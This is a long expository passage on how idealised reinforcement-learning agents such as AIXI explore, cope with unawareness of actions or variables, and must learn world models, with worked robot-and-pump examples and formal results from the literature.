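An *optimistic* agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its evidence has not yet ruled out. The robot with p at 0.05 would go to the switch on the first day, because a working pump is the best outcome it considers possible. It would also ignore the threat of hell as long as a more favourable hypothesis remained. According to Cohen and colleagues, optimism gives only a weak form of asymptotic optimality, and only in a restricted set of environments. In this weak form, the average shortfall over the agent's life goes to zero.

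An agent using *Thompson sampling* instead draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while draws again. With p at 0.05, the robot goes to the switch after 20 draws on average, and the chance that it still hasn't gone after 100 draws is about 0.6%. Bailing never lowers p, so the robot will eventually go to the switch. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in AIXI's huge class of environments, meaning that the *expected* shortfall goes to zero.

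An agent can lose a lot of reward by searching for the best option. In an example of Leike's, one known option gives a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Suppose n is 100 and the known option gives 0.99. A Bayesian agent that keeps taking the known option loses 1 point over 100 rounds, compared with always taking the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 50 options before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50 points to gain 0.01 a round. If the Bayesian agent discounts the future enough, it is right by its own standards not to search.

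Other agents seek information directly. *BayesExp*, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. It then follows the policy it expects to change its beliefs the most. *Inq*, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided that it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Both agents start with a finite amount to learn, so they explore less and less, but they never rule out exploring for good. Unlike an agent guided by the value of information, they seek facts whether or not those facts might improve their choices.

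In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) ran small versions of several of these agents in a 10-by-10 maze with one hidden reward dispenser. Thompson sampling started slowly, and in 50 runs it never found the dispenser before step 50. It still did better than a standard learner that explored by acting at random. An agent that sought only knowledge kept exploring long after it had found the dispenser and visited every square it could reach. Two others, which sought unpredictable observations instead of changes in their beliefs, stopped exploring when they encountered a source of random noise.

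A pure knowledge-seeker may well find the switch, but it would reset the switch to learn from it, not to dry the cellar. It would do the same with a switch it knew to be useless for the cellar if it expected to learn as much. BayesExp and Inq return to seeking reward between periods of exploration, so they can discover the link between the switch and a dry cellar while exploring and then use it for their goal.

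### When every mistake can be undone

Another reply is that the failures of Bayesian agents depend on environments with traps. Much research on reinforcement learning assumes *ergodic* environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no action can permanently ruin its prospects.

Leike, following Hutter, explains that this is enough if the agent considers only ergodic environments with finitely many states and looks further and further ahead as it gets older. Exploring the environment thoroughly takes a fixed number of steps. As the agent's horizon grows, those steps become a smaller and smaller part of it, until the agent loses almost nothing by exploring. The Bayesian agent then becomes optimal in the limit with probability 1.

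The result fails if the horizon doesn't grow, as the bandit shows. The robot can always go back to its bucket after trying the old switch, but with its discount factor d fixed at 0.9 and p at 0.05, it never tries the switch. If d rose over the years, the robot would try it once d passed about 0.947.

The other requirement is that the agent must also believe from the start that the environment has no traps. The dogmatic agent might live in an environment without traps and still stay in its routine because it believes that leaving could trap it. An agent that wrongly assumes it can undo anything will explore a dangerous environment as if it were safe.

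In environments with traps, no agent can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as one that knew the environment from the start. Leike's example has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 forever and the other gives 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever button the agent presses, there is a possible environment in which it gets 0 forever. Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem because it is a weaker standard. It compares the agent with the best it could do from its current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal.

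### The danger of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality may be what guarantees that an agent will find the step it needs. But Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will try practically everything, including things that may destroy it.

They consider an agent that has tried a course of action n times, with poor results, and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in it attempt n + 1 brings the highest possible reward for ever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop at n attempts. The same reasoning applies to every n, so the agent must keep repeating every computable course of action for ever, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

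Suppose one of those courses of action has at least a small, fixed chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. With unlimited attempts, the probability of survival is 0. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others. Their theorem is therefore that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

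The proof assumes that no course of action in the actual environment brings rewards close to the maximum forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The paper adds that the same result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time. In his thesis, Leike gives a short version of the dilemma, which he credits to Toby Ord: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it isn't asymptotically optimal.

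Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable that AIXI sometimes stops exploring. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. He was right not to jump, and they consider AIXI's choice reasonable for the same reason. An agent that leaves a necessary step untried may have judged the risk well on the evidence it had. Unlike the falsely certain robot, it doesn't need to be sure that the step is useless.

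They propose a compromise called *Mentee*, which explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it hands over control less and less and does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But it is only guaranteed to match the mentor, so if the mentor has never reset the switch and doesn't know what it does, Mentee may never find out either.

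An agent can also limit the danger by taking only actions that it can probably reverse. But it needs to know beforehand which actions those are, and it will miss any necessary step that it wrongly believes to be irreversible.

### Locks that random search can't open

Even an agent that faces no danger and never stops exploring can take far too long to find the steps it needs. Suppose the pump starts only after the robot chooses correctly between a left and a right lever n times in a row, and any wrong choice sends it back to the beginning. Researchers call such problems *combination locks*. A robot that pulls levers at random needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 pulls on average, and until it first succeeds, it gets no reward for getting closer.

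A robot that can see how far it has got and remembers what it has tried at each position does much better, because it makes at most one mistake per position. A mistake at position k ends a run of k pulls, so in the worst case the robot needs n(n + 1)/2 pulls for the failed runs and n for the successful one.

| Correct choices needed | Random pulls, on average | Systematic pulls, at most |
|---|---|---|
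| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 230 |
| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 495 |

Both robots start with the same levers and the same lack of knowledge, so the difference comes from how they explore. DQN failed to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge for a similar reason. Getting out takes a long series of correct moves, and random play seldom produces one.

However, systematic search is much faster than guessing only if the robot can see its progress. If it learns only after the last of 20 pulls whether the whole sequence was right, the best it can do is try the codes one by one. That takes about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as guessing at random with repeats.

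Like the robot with six switches, a Bayesian agent with a safe income would never try even a much shorter lock of this kind. Suppose it knows that one of the 1,024 ten-pull codes will earn it 1 point per round forever, and that it can earn 0.5 per round without the lock. With a discount factor of 0.999, searching until the lock opens is worth only about 0.1 per round, because the reward would come so late. Giving up partway is also no better than leaving the lock alone.

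## Agents that have no idea the step exists

A robot in front of a combination lock at least knows that the levers are there, but the unaware robot has never conceived of the switch, so it has nothing to try. At first it behaves just like a robot that gives the link a very small probability, but the two behave differently when something goes wrong.

Suppose there is time for a second attempt. One robot assigns a 1% probability to the pump needing a reset, 1% to the button being broken and 98% to the button working by itself. The unaware robot assigns 1% to a broken button and 99% to a working one. Both press the button and nothing happens. The first robot updates by Bayes' rule and now assigns 50% each to the reset and the broken button. A trip to the switch has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 points, so the robot goes. The second robot also applies Bayes' rule correctly, but it becomes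 certain that the button is broken, because the rule only moves probability between hypotheses that an agent already has. It would give up almost 10 points to have the button repaired.

Expected utility has the same limitation. An agent can rank only the policies it has conceived of, so making the goal more valuable can raise the rank of a low-ranked policy but not of one the agent has never thought of.

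Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility only if they could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, nobody before the late 19th century was aware of electrons, and someone who has forgotten the umbrella at the bottom of their bag is temporarily unaware of it. In their main example, an Australian conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, compares uprooting it by hand with releasing a moth that may eat it. She has overlooked a possible outcome, that the moth will eat native plants instead. Like the robot that has never thought of resetting the switch, she has also overlooked some options, such as a targeted chemical.

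### An action that finds other actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the Markov decision process to agents that are aware of only some of their actions. In each state, the agent can take an action it is aware of or a special action called *explore*. Exploring doesn't change the state, but it may make the agent aware of a new action.

They concentrate on missing actions because missing states cause less trouble. An agent that does something familiar and ends up in a new state discovers that state by arriving there. But an agent can remain unaware of an action however often it uses the ones it knows. For example, someone playing a video game for the first time may know about the arrow keys but not know that the game also responds to eye movements in front of the webcam.

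The model represents the difficulty of exploring with a *discovery probability* D(j, t). This is the probability that the t-th attempt in a state reveals a new action, given that j actions are still undiscovered there and the previous t − 1 attempts found nothing. How it changes with t depends on the search. It rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It can fall for a mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof, because they may start to doubt that there is one. It stays the same if each attempt is a random test from a fixed collection.

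An agent will explore only if it suspects there is something to find. Halpern and colleagues set aside the case of an agent that is unaware of its own unawareness, saying "we can simply ignore these actions". Their model is therefore about agents like the robot with the torn manual. The unaware robot faces an ordinary MDP with too few actions. It may learn to solve that smaller problem as well as possible, but its pump still won't run.

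### When endless searching is not enough

Even an agent that knows it is missing something may never find it. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, there is one state and the agent is aware of one action, which gives a reward of r₁ per round. It knows that exactly one other action exists and gives a larger reward, r₂. Exploring gives no reward, and the t-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)², so the chance is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and so on.

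To find the probability that the agent has found nothing after t attempts, one multiplies the probabilities of failure. Each of them splits into two fractions:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\left(\frac12\cdot\frac32\right)\left(\frac23\cdot\frac43\right)\cdots\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}\right)=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}.$$

Neighbouring fractions cancel, leaving only the first and the last. The chance that the agent has not found the better action is therefore 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.545 after 10 and about 0.505 after 100, and it stays above one half however long the agent searches. No search method can therefore give the agent an expected reward above (r₁ + r₂)/2 per round. If the actions are bailing out the cellar for 0.5 points a day and running a pump for 1, the limit is 0.75 points a day.

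An agent that discounts the future would give up much earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, another day of exploring is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 0.0101. That chance is 1/81 on the eighth attempt but only 1/100 on the ninth, so the robot explores for at most eight days. The chance that it goes back to its bucket without having found the pump is 10/18, or about 56%, even though it knew all along that a better action existed and exactly how much reward that action would bring.

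What matters in general is whether the discovery probabilities add up to a finite number. Let S be the sum of D(1, k) over the first t attempts, and let c be a number below 1 that none of these probabilities exceeds. If one action is missing, then

$$(1-c)^{S/c} \;\le\; \Pr(\text{nothing found after } t \text{ attempts}) \;\le\; e^{-S}.$$

If S grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to 0, so the agent will almost certainly find the action eventually. If S stays finite, the left-hand side stays above 0, and so does the chance of never finding the action. In the example, S approaches about 0.645, which puts that chance between 0.47 and 0.53, and the exact limit is 0.5.

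Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal results in every environment that fits what the agent knows. This holds even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions and the highest possible reward. If there is only one state, the sum must use D(j, t), where j is the number of missing actions. If the sum is infinite, an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible, and the time this takes depends on how fast the sum grows.

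| Chance of success on attempt t | Sum of the chances | Attempts for a 90% chance of discovery | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Grows like t | 22 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Grows like ln t | 9 | 99 |
| 1 − (1 + ln t)/(1 + ln(t + 1)) | Grows like ln(ln t) | About 8,100 | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | Approaches 0.645 | Never | Never |

In the third row the agent is certain to find the action eventually, but too late to help anyone who needs a pump. The first row is more typical of a random search through a finite collection of actions that the designers understand. Halpern and colleagues give a helicopter's controls as an example. Engineers can program a humanoid robot to walk on a level floor, but they can hardly program every movement it would need on uneven rocks, so it almost certainly has to discover some of them by exploring. But if discovery is so unlikely that the search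 would take exponentially long, engineers have to design the actions themselves.

It usually makes no difference whether the agent knows how many actions are missing. The exception is a strange case in which each extra missing action makes discovery harder, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). An agent that knows at most 10 actions are missing can be 99% sure of finding one within 990 attempts. An agent that doesn't know of any limit can't conclude much from 990 failures, because if 8,910 actions were missing, it would have had a 90% chance of failing every time.

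### How URMAX searches

URMAX, the algorithm that learns whenever learning is possible, extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz for agents that know all their actions but not what the actions do. RMAX starts with a model in which every action brings the highest possible reward forever. Planning with this model leads it to try unfamiliar actions. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces its optimistic assumption with the results it observed. At every stage, it is either earning close to the maximum or likely to learn something.

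URMAX treats exploring as one more action of this kind. After exploring a state K₀ times, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, which rules out any further exploring in that state during the current run. K₀ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0} D(1,t) \;\ge\; \ln\frac{4N}{\delta},$$

where N is a limit on the number of states and δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept. By the upper bound above, the agent then has a chance of at most δ/4N of finding nothing in a state where there is something to find. With 10 states and δ at 0.05, the target is ln 800, or about 6.68. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, K₀ is 67. If the chances are 1/(t + 1), it is about 1,220. If they are 1/(t + 1)², the sum never gets past 0.645, so there is no K₀.

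The agent needn't know in advance the number of states or actions, the maximum reward, or how long a good policy must run to get close to its long-run average reward. URMAX starts with low guesses for these values, then raises them and restarts after each run. Between runs, it follows the policy it has just computed long enough that the next round of tests hardly affects its average reward.

It does need to know the discovery probabilities, though. That is a demanding requirement for an agent that does not know what it is looking for, and the table shows how much depends on them. Discovering an action also doesn't tell the agent what the action does. A robot that discovers the switch still has to try it, possibly many times, so at first it is in the same position as the uncertain robot.

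### Advice from someone who knows more

In MDPs with unawareness, the agent discovers new actions by chance. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, instead give the agent an expert to learn from. They had in mind cases such as a doctor who prescribes a drug and then hears from a senior pharmacologist that it harms people with a newly discovered genetic trait. The doctor asked about the drug, and the answer introduced a factor the doctor had never considered.

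The agent describes each state by the values of several variables, but it may be unaware of some variables and some actions. An expert watches and occasionally says that a different action would have been better. The expert does this only if it hasn't spoken for a while, the agent is losing more than the expert will tolerate, and a better action was available. If the expert mentions an unfamiliar action, the agent adds it to its list. The agent does not have to ask for advice or suspect that it needs any, so the method can help even an agent that does not know it is missing something.

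The advice can also reveal missing variables. Suppose the switch is out of position on Monday, and a colleague tells the robot it should have reset the switch before pressing start. On Tuesday someone else has already reset the switch, and the colleague says the robot should have gone straight to the button. If the robot doesn't keep track of the switch's position, the two days look the same to it, and the advice seems contradictory. In Innes and Lascarides' method, the agent asks what was different, and the expert names a variable. The agent also asks for a missing variable if it gets different rewards in situations that look identical, because in their setting the reward depends only on the state.

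The agent's losses provably fall, in time, to a level the expert tolerates, whatever the agent was unaware of at the start, provided that every variable matters to the best policy. In one test, a robot had to buy coffee for its owner, and it got wet if it went out in the rain without an umbrella. The robot started out aware of only one of the four actions, moving, and one of the six variables, whether its owner had coffee. It soon learned the best policy. The method also worked in a simulated factory with 14 actions and 14 variables, where the agent at first thought its only aim was to connect two parts.

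With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. It was already doing well enough that the expert said nothing, and the umbrella would have improved its results only slightly. This resembles the agents that stop exploring because their routine is good enough, except that here the expert's standards determine when learning stops. The expert in these experiments also knows everything about the task, never makes a mistake and always wants to help. An agent won't learn about the switch this way if its colleagues don't know about it either.

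### What to believe after a discovery

An agent that has just learned of the switch has to decide how likely the switch is to matter. Bayes' rule gives a way to revise a probability given new evidence, but the agent has no earlier probability to revise.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent should keep the *relative* probabilities of the possibilities it already had in mind. If A and B are two such possibilities that exclude each other, and P and P⁺ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, then

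$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it reverses ordinary learning. An agent ordinarily learns by ruling out possibilities and dividing their probability among the rest, in proportion to how probable each already was. In reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities give up probability in those same proportions to make room for new ones. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's first probabilities either.

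Under this rule, hearing about the switch may not be enough to send the robot there. Suppose it has time for one attempt and was 80% sure that the button would work by itself. Someone then mentions the switch. The rule keeps the odds at 4 to 1, so going straight to the button is still worth 8. Let x be the probability that a reset would help if the button alone would fail. Making the trip first is worth

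$$10\,(0.8 + 0.2x) - 3 = 5 + 2x,$$

which is at most 7. The robot goes straight to the button whatever x is, and any robot that was more than 70% sure of the button would do the same.

One could object that people don't usually install reset switches on pumps that never need resetting, so hearing about the switch should make the robot less sure of the button. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, make this kind of objection to the rule as a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, your partner tells you she has to work late, but you then see her going into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely *relative to* their just being good friends, although you were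 already aware of both possibilities.

A defender of the rule could say that in such cases you first become aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old odds alone, and then learn something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson think the second stage is unmotivated, since you receive no further evidence after the first. They accept that the rule may be right in the narrower settings its defenders designed it for. In the pump example, the robot can end up with the same probabilities under either description. If its confidence in the button falls to 0.5 and it sets x at 0.8, the trip is worth 6 and going straight to the button is worth 5, so it makes the trip.

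Karni and Vierø's framework also treats a missing step differently from a missing link. A state in this framework assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give four possible states. Discovering a third act would raise the number to eight, and discovering a third consequence instead would raise it to nine. Because the states cover every pairing of known acts and consequences, an agent that knows of an act and a consequence can always conceive of a link between them. If it misses the link, it has given the link a probability of zero, which is false certainty in the terms used for the robots.

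One of their examples shows why this may be too simple. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls became breeding grounds for the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, and in this framework they were certain that one did not affect the other. That would be accurate if they had considered a link and rejected it, but it probably had not occurred to them, so "unaware of the link" seems a better description.

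### Putting a value on what one cannot describe

All of this concerns an agent that has already made its discovery. Before the discovery, an agent that knows it is unaware of something has to decide whether to look for it without being able to describe it. Halpern and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving the agent the probabilities of discovery and, in their example, the reward for the missing action. Without these figures, it is less clear how the agent should choose.

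According to Steele and Stefánsson, several philosophers and economists have suggested versions of adding a *catch-all* to the agent's model, a hypothesis that stands for "something I haven't thought of". The agent gives the catch-all a probability like any other hypothesis, perhaps based on experience. Suppose the robot with the torn manual is sure that the pump won't start without the missing step, and searching the building would lose it 3 points. If such searches have turned up the missing step four times in ten, the expected value of this one is 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1, so the robot searches.

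A robot with no such record may have no good reason to choose 0.4 over 0.1 or 0.6. Karni and Vierø describe work by Kochov in which an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete has a set of probability distributions instead of one. If the robot's probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.6, the search is worth anything from −2 to 3. A cautious robot that judges the search by its lowest value would stay where it is. Whether the robot ever comes across the switch can therefore depend on which approach it uses.

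*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, defends ordinary probabilities. DiGiovanni's premise is that to prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to consider all the consequences, would prefer it too. The essay treats unawareness as a limit on computation, so our present evaluation is a rough estimate of the one we would reach if we could finish calculating. On this view, a single probability distribution is a natural way to represent the remaining uncertainty. This seems right for a robot that has the relevant facts but has not yet put them together. It is less convincing for a robot that has no evidence of a switch, because more computation would not supply the evidence.

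Steele and Stefánsson take a position in between. They agree that nobody can predict what they will become aware of, and that a discovery can change a person's beliefs in unpredictable ways. But people do learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to have overlooked something, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that a fairly modest extension of Bayesian theory can represent this. For example, a robot that has used many unfamiliar machines might learn to expect hidden controls. It would then be aware that it might be missing a control, although it still wouldn't know where the control on this machine was.

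### An agent that leaves itself out of the world

AIXI, the idealised agent with a hypothesis for every computable environment, never has to add a pump or a switch to its list. But it leaves out the machine that is running it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They mention a common comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a rule that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The actions come from outside the rule, and AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that produces them.

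AIXI can act badly even if it has the right rule for how the world responds to its actions. Suppose ten rounds are left, and working earns 1 point per round. Opening its own casing earns 2 points once but damages its circuits, so that afterwards the machine can only wait, which earns nothing. AIXI calculates that opening the casing is worth 2 + 9 = 11, because it assumes that it will choose the best action in each of the nine later rounds. Working throughout is worth only 10, so it opens the casing and ends up with 2. The rule was correct about how many points each action would earn, but it could not express that AIXI's later actions depended on its circuits.

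AIXI cannot represent that destroying its hardware would end it, because none of its hypotheses includes the fact that the hardware chooses its actions. It can represent that rewards stop for good once the hardware's casing is open, and if it gave this hypothesis enough weight, it would leave the casing alone. But the hypothesis is just a regularity about rewards, like the threat of hell in the dogmatic prior, and AIXI can't test it without opening the casing. Bostrom lists self-preservation among the things that most agents would pursue, but AIXI could at best protect its hardware without representing that the hardware chooses its actions.

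AIXI also cannot represent other agents of its own kind. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program could approximate from below, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's own calculation is too hard to approximate this way. If an environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses therefore don't include the true environment.

Researchers have tried to make AIXI part of the world it reasons about by changing what its hypotheses can describe. In Reflective AIXI, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the hypotheses can use a device called a reflective oracle. This makes the agent and its possible environments equally hard to compute, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but they note that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat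 improvements to itself. Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment.

Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which uses a single set of hypotheses to predict both its actions and its observations. One hypothesis could be that once the casing is open, the machine only ever waits. But they prove that if an adversary chose the actions, joint AIXI could fail to learn even an environment in which each observation copies the action before it. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 solves this for environments without randomness, but whether it works for other environments is an open question. Joint AIXI also still plans as if it were free to choose all its later actions. When it considers opening the casing and then continuing to work, it sets aside the hypothesis that it would only wait, because that hypothesis rules out continuing to work. It could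 therefore open the casing even if it had the right hypothesis about its circuits.

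## Whether greater capability removes the ignorance

AIXI has unlimited computing power, yet it can misjudge what will happen if it opens its own casing. Computing power alone therefore doesn't establish premise 3, that the agent believes in the link. But people who call an agent capable usually mean that it succeeds at many different tasks, and such an agent presumably knows a good deal about the world. One could then repair the numbered argument by adding that sufficiently capable agents know what their goals require. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that come close to this claim, one about agents that cope with many changes to their environment and the other about agents that achieve many goals.

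### Coping with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it does well however its environment changes. They represent the environment with a causal influence model, in which the agent makes one decision. A change alters one variable independently of the others, for example by fixing the switch in one position, and several changes can each occur with some probability. The agent receives a description of the change. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

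If the agent has no regret under any such change, then in almost all environments its policies determine the entire causal graph upstream of its utility, along with the probabilities in it. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model P′ with

$$\big|P'(v \mid \text{causes of } v) - P(v \mid \text{causes of } v)\big| \le \gamma(\delta), \qquad \gamma(0) = 0,$$

where γ grows in proportion to δ as long as δ is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret.

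The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot can't touch the pump or the switch, and only decides each evening whether to put out sandbags. Putting them out loses it 3 points. If the pump doesn't run and there are no sandbags, the robot loses 10. The pump always runs when the switch is in position, and otherwise fails to run with probability r. An observer arranges for the switch to be out of position with probability q, tells the robot what q is and watches what it does. Without sandbags the robot expects to lose 10qr points, so it should put them out once qr is above 0.3. If it starts doing so when q reaches 0.5, r must be 0.6. The observer can therefore work out how strongly the pump depends on the switch from the robot's decisions alone, so the robot's policy must contain that information.

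A robot's decisions reveal less about r if it has some regret, meaning that it falls short of the best policy. If it may fall short by up to 0.5 points, it could change its decision anywhere between qr = 0.25 and qr = 0.35, so a change at q = 0.5 shows only that r is between 0.5 and 0.7. If it may fall short by only up to 0.1 points, the same change shows that r is between 0.58 and 0.62.

A robot can also miss a weak link completely. Suppose the observer sometimes cuts the pump's power as well. A robot that ignores the switch then loses at most 7r points more than it has to, and it loses the most when the power is off just under 30% of the time and the switch is always out of position. If r is below about 0.07, the robot can ignore the switch and stay within an allowance of 0.5. But if the pump never runs without the switch, r is 1 and the robot can lose 7 points by ignoring it. Links to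 strictly necessary conditions are therefore among the hardest for a low-regret agent to miss.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an essay on the theorem, explains why the result extends to indirect causes of an agent's utility. To keep control of its utility through every disturbance, an agent has to take account of whatever affects the utility directly, then of whatever affects those things, and so on back through the causal graph. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

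The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect utility by changing the environment, a restriction that matters more for the pump. It therefore applies to the robot with the sandbags but not to the original robot, which gets its points by moving the switch. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequential decisions.

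### Achieving many goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does cover agents that act on their environment. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can see its current state and reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

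A goal is a list of things to bring about in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the length of its longest list. Richens and colleagues call an agent competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal ψ of at most that depth

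$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

With δ at 0.1, the agent must have at least 90% of the best possible chance of success. For n above 1, they prove that one can work out an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P from such an agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose the worn pump has a 60% chance of starting after a reset. The robot must first press a green or a blue button and then try the pump ten times, with a reset before each try. If it presses green, it succeeds only if the pump starts more than r times, and if it presses blue, only if the pump starts r times or fewer. Green is the better choice when r is 5, with a 63% chance of success, and blue is better when r is 6, with a 62% chance.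 An optimal robot therefore switches from green to blue at r = 6, which it would do only if the pump's chance of starting were between about 55% and 65%. More tries narrow this range, but they also make the goal deeper.

The table shows the largest error the theorem allows for a transition that happens half the time and one that happens one time in a hundred.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
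|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.236 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 | 0.014 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very deep goals must still have a fairly accurate model. But an error of 0.015 is enough for it to treat a transition with a probability of 0.01 as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that agents need not learn such rare transitions.

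In the original pump problem, every transition probability is 1 or 0, so the largest possible error is 0. An agent that tries to reach its goal in an impossible way when a possible one exists has no chance of success, which falls short of any fraction of the best chance. The theorem's assumptions hold if somebody can stop the pump and move the switch back, so that the robot can always return to where it started. In that case, no robot that is competent in this sense can be falsely certain that the switch doesn't matter.

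Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if each of its goals has to come true immediately after its next action. They construct a myopic agent whose policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so observers can't infer anything about them from its behaviour. For example, if the switch is out of position, no action can start the pump immediately. Every action is then equally good for a myopic robot with that goal, so it can be optimal without ever resetting the switch.

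Richens and colleagues trained agents on random movements through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. However long it trained, each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low *average* regret across a set of test goals. It proves that the memory of agents that see only part of their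 environment must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

### Capability defined as success

These theorems are good evidence that an agent can't be both widely successful and widely ignorant. But we can use them to predict a particular step only after establishing that the agent is competent. Suppose we count a robot as capable only if it can get the pump running. A capable robot will then reset the switch, because no other plan works. This definition assumes the success we wanted to explain, and it rules out the falsely certain robot as a counterexample only by not counting it as capable.

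Richens and colleagues also discuss an agent whose policy does well only in its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Applied to the falsely certain robot, it would recover a model in which the button works by itself. An agent's model has to be accurate only if the agent succeeds in the actual environment.

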